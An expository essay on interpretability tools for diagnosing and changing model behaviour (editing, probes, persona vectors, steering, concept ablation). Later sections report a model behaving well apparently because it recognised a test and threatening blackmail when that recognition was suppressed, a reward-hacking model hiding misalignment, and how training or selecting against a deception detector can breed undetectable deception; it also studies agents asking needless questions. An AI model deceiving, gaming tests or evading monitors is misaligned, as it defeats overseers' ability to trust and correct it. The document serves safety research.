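In causal tracing, a large effect at certain layers suggests that those layers carry the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they are also the best layers to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then edited the model at various layers to make it give a false answer instead. At layer 6, the usual choice for such edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

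The edits worked almost everywhere except in the last layer, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the results were similar with other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up gradually from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Similarly, any editor of a newspaper article can correct a mistake that someone else introduced.

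Earlier work studied simple facts in two older models, but later work has found the same gap elsewhere. Researchers identified a few attention heads that seemed to control whether a model answers truthfully, and supported this by showing that editing those heads worked. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that the best possible edits to 16 randomly chosen heads worked just as well. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the diagnosis behind it was right.

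Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, taught a model invented facts by training known sets of weights, so they knew where each fact was stored. A scoring method identified the right set almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance). Yet training the set that stored a fact was the better way to make the model forget it for only 17 of 36 facts. LoRA, a common method that trains a small group of added weights, gave the better result for 35 of the 36.

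Qian and colleagues therefore rank parts of the model by what the planned training would do to them. They use gradients to estimate the effect of a small training step on each part:

*score ≈ (predicted forgetting − predicted damage to other knowledge) ÷ unrelated change*

This method of choosing what to train uses internals for prediction instead of diagnosis. Combined with a later check on whether to switch parts, it did better on average than ten other methods in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several margins were close to zero. With a different training objective, some of the other methods did better.

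Knowledge of a network's internals also goes out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that the components behind skills that rely on attention change drastically during training, while those that hold factual knowledge tend to stay in place. An agent that kept changing its skills would have to keep updating its knowledge of its internals. This is a mild version of the problem Roden raises for agents that can change anything about themselves.

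### Why some agents ask needless questions

An agent's behaviour and its own account of it may not be enough to diagnose a habit. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied five open models that often asked unnecessary questions. For example, if a user told a model to send the draft addressed to Sam, it might ask which draft, although there was only one. Four of the models did this for 84% to 90% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, for 36%.

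The researchers tested whether the agent asked needless questions because it mistook clear requests for ambiguous ones, as an observer would probably guess. They trained one probe to read from the activations whether the request was ambiguous, and another to read whether the model was about to ask. In the four models that asked most, the first probe indicated a clear request even when the model went on to ask. Shifting the activations along that probe's direction made almost no difference in the two models where they tried it. In Phi-4, however, the needless questions did go with signs of uncertainty. Practice at recognising clear requests might therefore help Phi-4, but the other four models already had that ability.

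Shifting the activations along the second probe's direction turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions. Random directions at the same layers changed none, but the researchers tested them only with a gentler version of the procedure. With that version, the probe's direction changed 12% to 20% of the questions in four of the models and 75% in Phi-4.

Zavattari and colleagues then made the shift only when the probes indicated that the request was clear and that the model was about to ask. They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with three sets of 200 new requests. Failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, while the model lost only two to four of about 93 useful questions in each set. Telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions did not help. A simulated supervisor that watched some of the requests had to step in slightly more often. A larger, newer model might follow the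 instruction better.

The same knowledge was a less reliable guide to a permanent change. The researchers fine-tuned the models on corrected examples, training either all layers or only those where the shift had worked. In Qwen, the restricted training passed every test in all three runs, whereas ordinary fine-tuning removed too many useful questions. In the other four families, ordinary fine-tuning passed in nine of ten runs, while the restricted version usually failed or gave inconsistent results. The researchers had written down a rule for predicting which models would suit restricted training, but both that rule and a revised one failed.

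They also found a fault that needed no interpretability tool. Three models repeated a question the user had already answered, at rates of 45% to 67%. The problem disappeared when the harness showed the agent its own previous question. An agent that had started by examining its activations might have spent a long time editing weights to compensate for text missing from its input.

### Tracing a habit to its training data

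Sometimes a diagnosis identifies the training data that caused a habit, so nobody has to work out which weights to edit. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions from a natural language autoencoder to find the mismatched training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected language switches.

In one conversation, the model answered in Russian after the user had mentioned vodka. The word doesn't seem to have caused the switch, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached it, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers examined five conversations, each of which switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions kept mentioning that language well before the switch and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

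These references were so persistent, and so often came before any plausible clue, that the researchers suspected the training data was the cause. The obvious fix is to correct or remove the faulty examples and retrain.

This is a good example of using knowledge of internals to find a cause, but the researchers did not compare it with a simpler search. A program that checked whether each question and answer were in the same language could also have found the faulty examples, but the descriptions gave the researchers a reason to look for that mismatch. Asking the model might have misled them, because vodka would have been a convincing explanation.

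The descriptions also helped with a stranger fault. Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its written calculations kept arriving at 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers.

### Using internals to control what training teaches

Finding faulty data after training is expensive if the agent then has to train again. *Persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, can give a warning beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to make one from nothing more than a description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. An automated process gets the model to produce some replies that show the trait and some that do not, then compares them:

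*persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it*

Researchers forecast a dataset's effect by measuring how far its replies lie along the vector, compared with the replies the model would have written. If they lie further towards flattery, training on them will probably make the model more flattering. The forecast covers only traits for which someone has made a vector. Someone training a model to be cooperative might not think to check whether it also becomes more willing to help with harmful requests, a side effect that Hunter and colleagues found.

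The same vector can limit the change. In *preventative steering*, as *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes it, researchers add the unwanted trait's vector to the activations during training and stop adding it afterwards:

*activations during training = normal activations + strength × persona vector*

If researchers add the flattery vector during training, the model already flatters people, so training changes its weights less to match flattering examples. When they remove the vector, less of the flattery remains. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Chen and Arditi favoured this method because it preserved the model's abilities, but they did not test whether the model still refused harmful requests. Steering a model while it is in use can weaken its refusals, so an agent that trained itself this way would need to check for the same side effect.

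*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues published in 2025, blocks an unwanted concept instead of supplying it. It addresses cases where a model learns more from its training than anyone intended. For instance, training on insecure code can make some models behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. Researchers use an interpretability tool to find directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept, and remove them during training:

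*new activation = activation − (its component along the concept's direction)*

The model then has to learn the task from the same training examples without using that concept. This could help an agent that cannot find examples that teach only the lesson it wants. The agent would still have to recognise the unwanted concept, and the model might still learn the same habit through another direction.

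*Inoculation prompting* is a simpler way to limit what training teaches. Researchers place an instruction to show the unwanted trait before the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that this can suppress the trait without access to activations, but *Don't Inoculate Everything* cites a case in which the instruction also suppressed a trait that the training was supposed to teach. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares all three approaches across nine training tasks, measuring both how much of the unwanted trait remains and how much of the wanted one the model learns. The second measure is needed because a method that stopped the model from learning anything would also remove the unwanted trait completely.

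Another method grew out of research on the J-space, the small part of Claude's activations that holds what it is in a position to say. If Claude also reasons with these patterns, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it behaves there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with *counterfactual reflection training*:

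1. Claude Haiku 4.5 began 10,000 tasks, and the researchers cut each one off at a random point.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Haiku wrote a reflection with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. The researchers removed the principles and trained Haiku to write the reflection without them.

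The researchers never trained Haiku on the behaviour they wanted, and the test prompts did not ask it to reflect. In one test, Haiku had to give a progress report in 27 situations where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had created one itself. In the other, it was given 100 roles with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. In the table, 0 is fully honest and 1 is fully dishonest. The last two columns show the results of blocking J-space patterns that had become more active after training, such as those for "ethical" and "truth".

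| Test | Original model | After training | Original model, patterns blocked | After training, patterns blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Following an instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Blocking the patterns undid most of the improvement in the first test and about half of it in the second. In the second test it also made the original model less honest, so some of that loss was not specific to the training. The results support the theory behind the method. But they do not show that the method works better than training directly on honest answers, because the comparison was with an untrained model.

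### When a prompt works as well

In principle, an agent that can find a concept in its activations could change its behaviour by adding or removing that concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works compared with giving a model instructions. The tests used two small Gemma models and 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of four layers.

In one test, each method had to detect whether a text contained the concept. In the other, it had to make the model work the concept into its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's request and being fluent, and the researchers combined the ratings:

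*score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)*

An answer that scored zero on any of these scored zero overall, so a method could not succeed just by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge". The table shows average results. For detection, chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering the model (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
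| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but one of the worst for steering. Its advantage in detection was small. The prompting score came from a language model that only read the text, and a simple count of words reached 0.914. However, these concepts were visible in the text, and tools that examine internals are more useful when a state affects behaviour without appearing in what the model writes.

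Sparse autoencoders have done better since. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought poor labels had held them back. They relabelled features by matching them to the tags people give their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, and chose the best steering strength for each feature separately. On several topics, the features then steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, so more accurate knowledge of what the features did probably improved control. But prompting also scored higher with the new labels and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less suitable for everyday use than for research.

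Prompting does not always work better than steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering raised a model's tendency to make things up by over 60 points more than prompting did, but was 40 to 60 points worse at making a model play a profession or a person such as Marie Curie. Training may lead models to resist an instruction to be inaccurate, whereas they readily play a character. An agent would usually want to reduce its tendency to make things up, though, and a method that is good at increasing that tendency may not be good at reducing it.

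Changing the prompt can also be the quickest way to find a cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a line of code that rewarded even numbers, then had a user ask for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number, which was enough to identify the cause. With the prompt back in place, the researchers edited a description of Claude's activations so that even numbers brought a penalty, and changed the activations to match. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, which showed that its internal representation of the reward mattered too. The effect depended on small details, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of Claude.

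Interpretability tools can also require a lot of compute. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so applying it to every token of a long conversation is impractical. Training one for a 27-billion-parameter model took 16 specialised processors a day and a half, and an agent could run a great many tests on itself with that much compute.

### What the tools add to each kind of knowledge

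Tools can already replace introspection on some narrow diagnostic questions. For example, a probe can show that an agent registered a request as clear before asking about it, and the agent's explanation would add little. Behavioural tests are still the better starting point, because changing the prompt or harness can reveal causes outside the network.

For *prediction*, tools mainly supplement tests. Persona vectors can screen training data for traits someone already has in mind, and gradients can help identify which weights to train. Knowing where a model stores something has so far added little. An agent that can try an edit on a copy of itself will usually learn more from the trial than from the tools, though the tools can help it choose which edits to try. The tools have little useful introspection to replace, because models have done little better than chance at forecasting the effects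 of their own training.

Tools help least with *evaluation*, because reading an agent's activations cannot settle which standard it should judge itself by. But they can show whether a test measures what it should. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails the executive in a staged scenario that gives it the opportunity. Anthropic found patterns for "fake" and "fictional" in the model's J-space before it had written anything. When researchers switched off these and similar patterns, Claude threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test. The altered model was in an unnatural state, so this result does not show how often the normal model would blackmail someone in a real situation.

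Interpretability tools can supplement ordinary monitoring by helping to *detect* faults that leave no visible sign. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had been trained in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. They gave it 40 ordinary programming requests and read its J-space at the start of each reply. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were prominent there, but hardly appeared in a version of the model without that training. Further safety training weakened this signal without removing it, and the model then behaved well in conversation but not in longer programming tasks.

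The researchers knew what was wrong with this model and which words to count. An agent looking for an unknown fault would not have such a list. The signal also disappeared when the request was unrelated to programming. For a plain loss of performance, a simpler alarm may be enough, like the one that was triggered when a game-playing program's success rate had halved.

### Training against a reading

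An agent that finds deception in its own activations might train itself until the tool no longer detects any. It could do this by adding a penalty to its normal training objective:

*training objective = error on the task + penalty × amount of deception the tool detects*

Training can lower the penalty by making the agent less deceptive, or by changing how its activations represent deception so that the tool misses it. Both changes score equally well on the objective unless deception also helps with the task, in which case the second scores better.

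Selection creates a similar problem. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 altered versions of itself, of which 100 are deceptive, and its tool detects 90 of those with no false alarms. Rejecting the 90 leaves 10 deceptive versions among 910, which reduces the share from 10% to about 1%, but rerunning the tool will not find the remaining ten. If deceptive versions score higher on the task, the agent may choose one of them as the best of the 910 and take the tool's failure to flag it as a sign that it is honest. If the agent repeats the process with that version's descendants, it will be selecting for deception that the tool cannot detect.

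The editing experiments suggest that a network has plenty of room for training to improve a reading without changing the behaviour. Hase and colleagues could override a fact at many layers. In two of the models that asked needless questions, researchers could change what the activations indicated about ambiguity with almost no effect on what the models did.

Natural language autoencoders have a related weakness. The finished tools showed little sign of a private code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce one. If training the tool can separate its words from their meaning, then training a model so that the tool describes it in reassuring terms would carry a similar risk.

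Methods that control training through a model's internals may make readings of those internals less reliable, even when training does not penalize the readings. After concept ablation, the absence of a concept along the blocked direction is weaker evidence that the model has not learned it, because the model may have learned it elsewhere. Counterfactual reflection training fills the J-space with words about honesty. Blocking those words made Haiku less honest, so they seem to contribute to its honesty, but their presence alone becomes a less reliable guide to how a model trained this way will behave.

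The language-switching case avoided this problem because the descriptions led researchers to faulty training examples, which they could correct without rewarding the model for a better description. An agent could also keep one tool out of both training and selection, and use it only to check the result. But if the agent kept trying new versions until one passed this check, it would be selecting against that tool as well.
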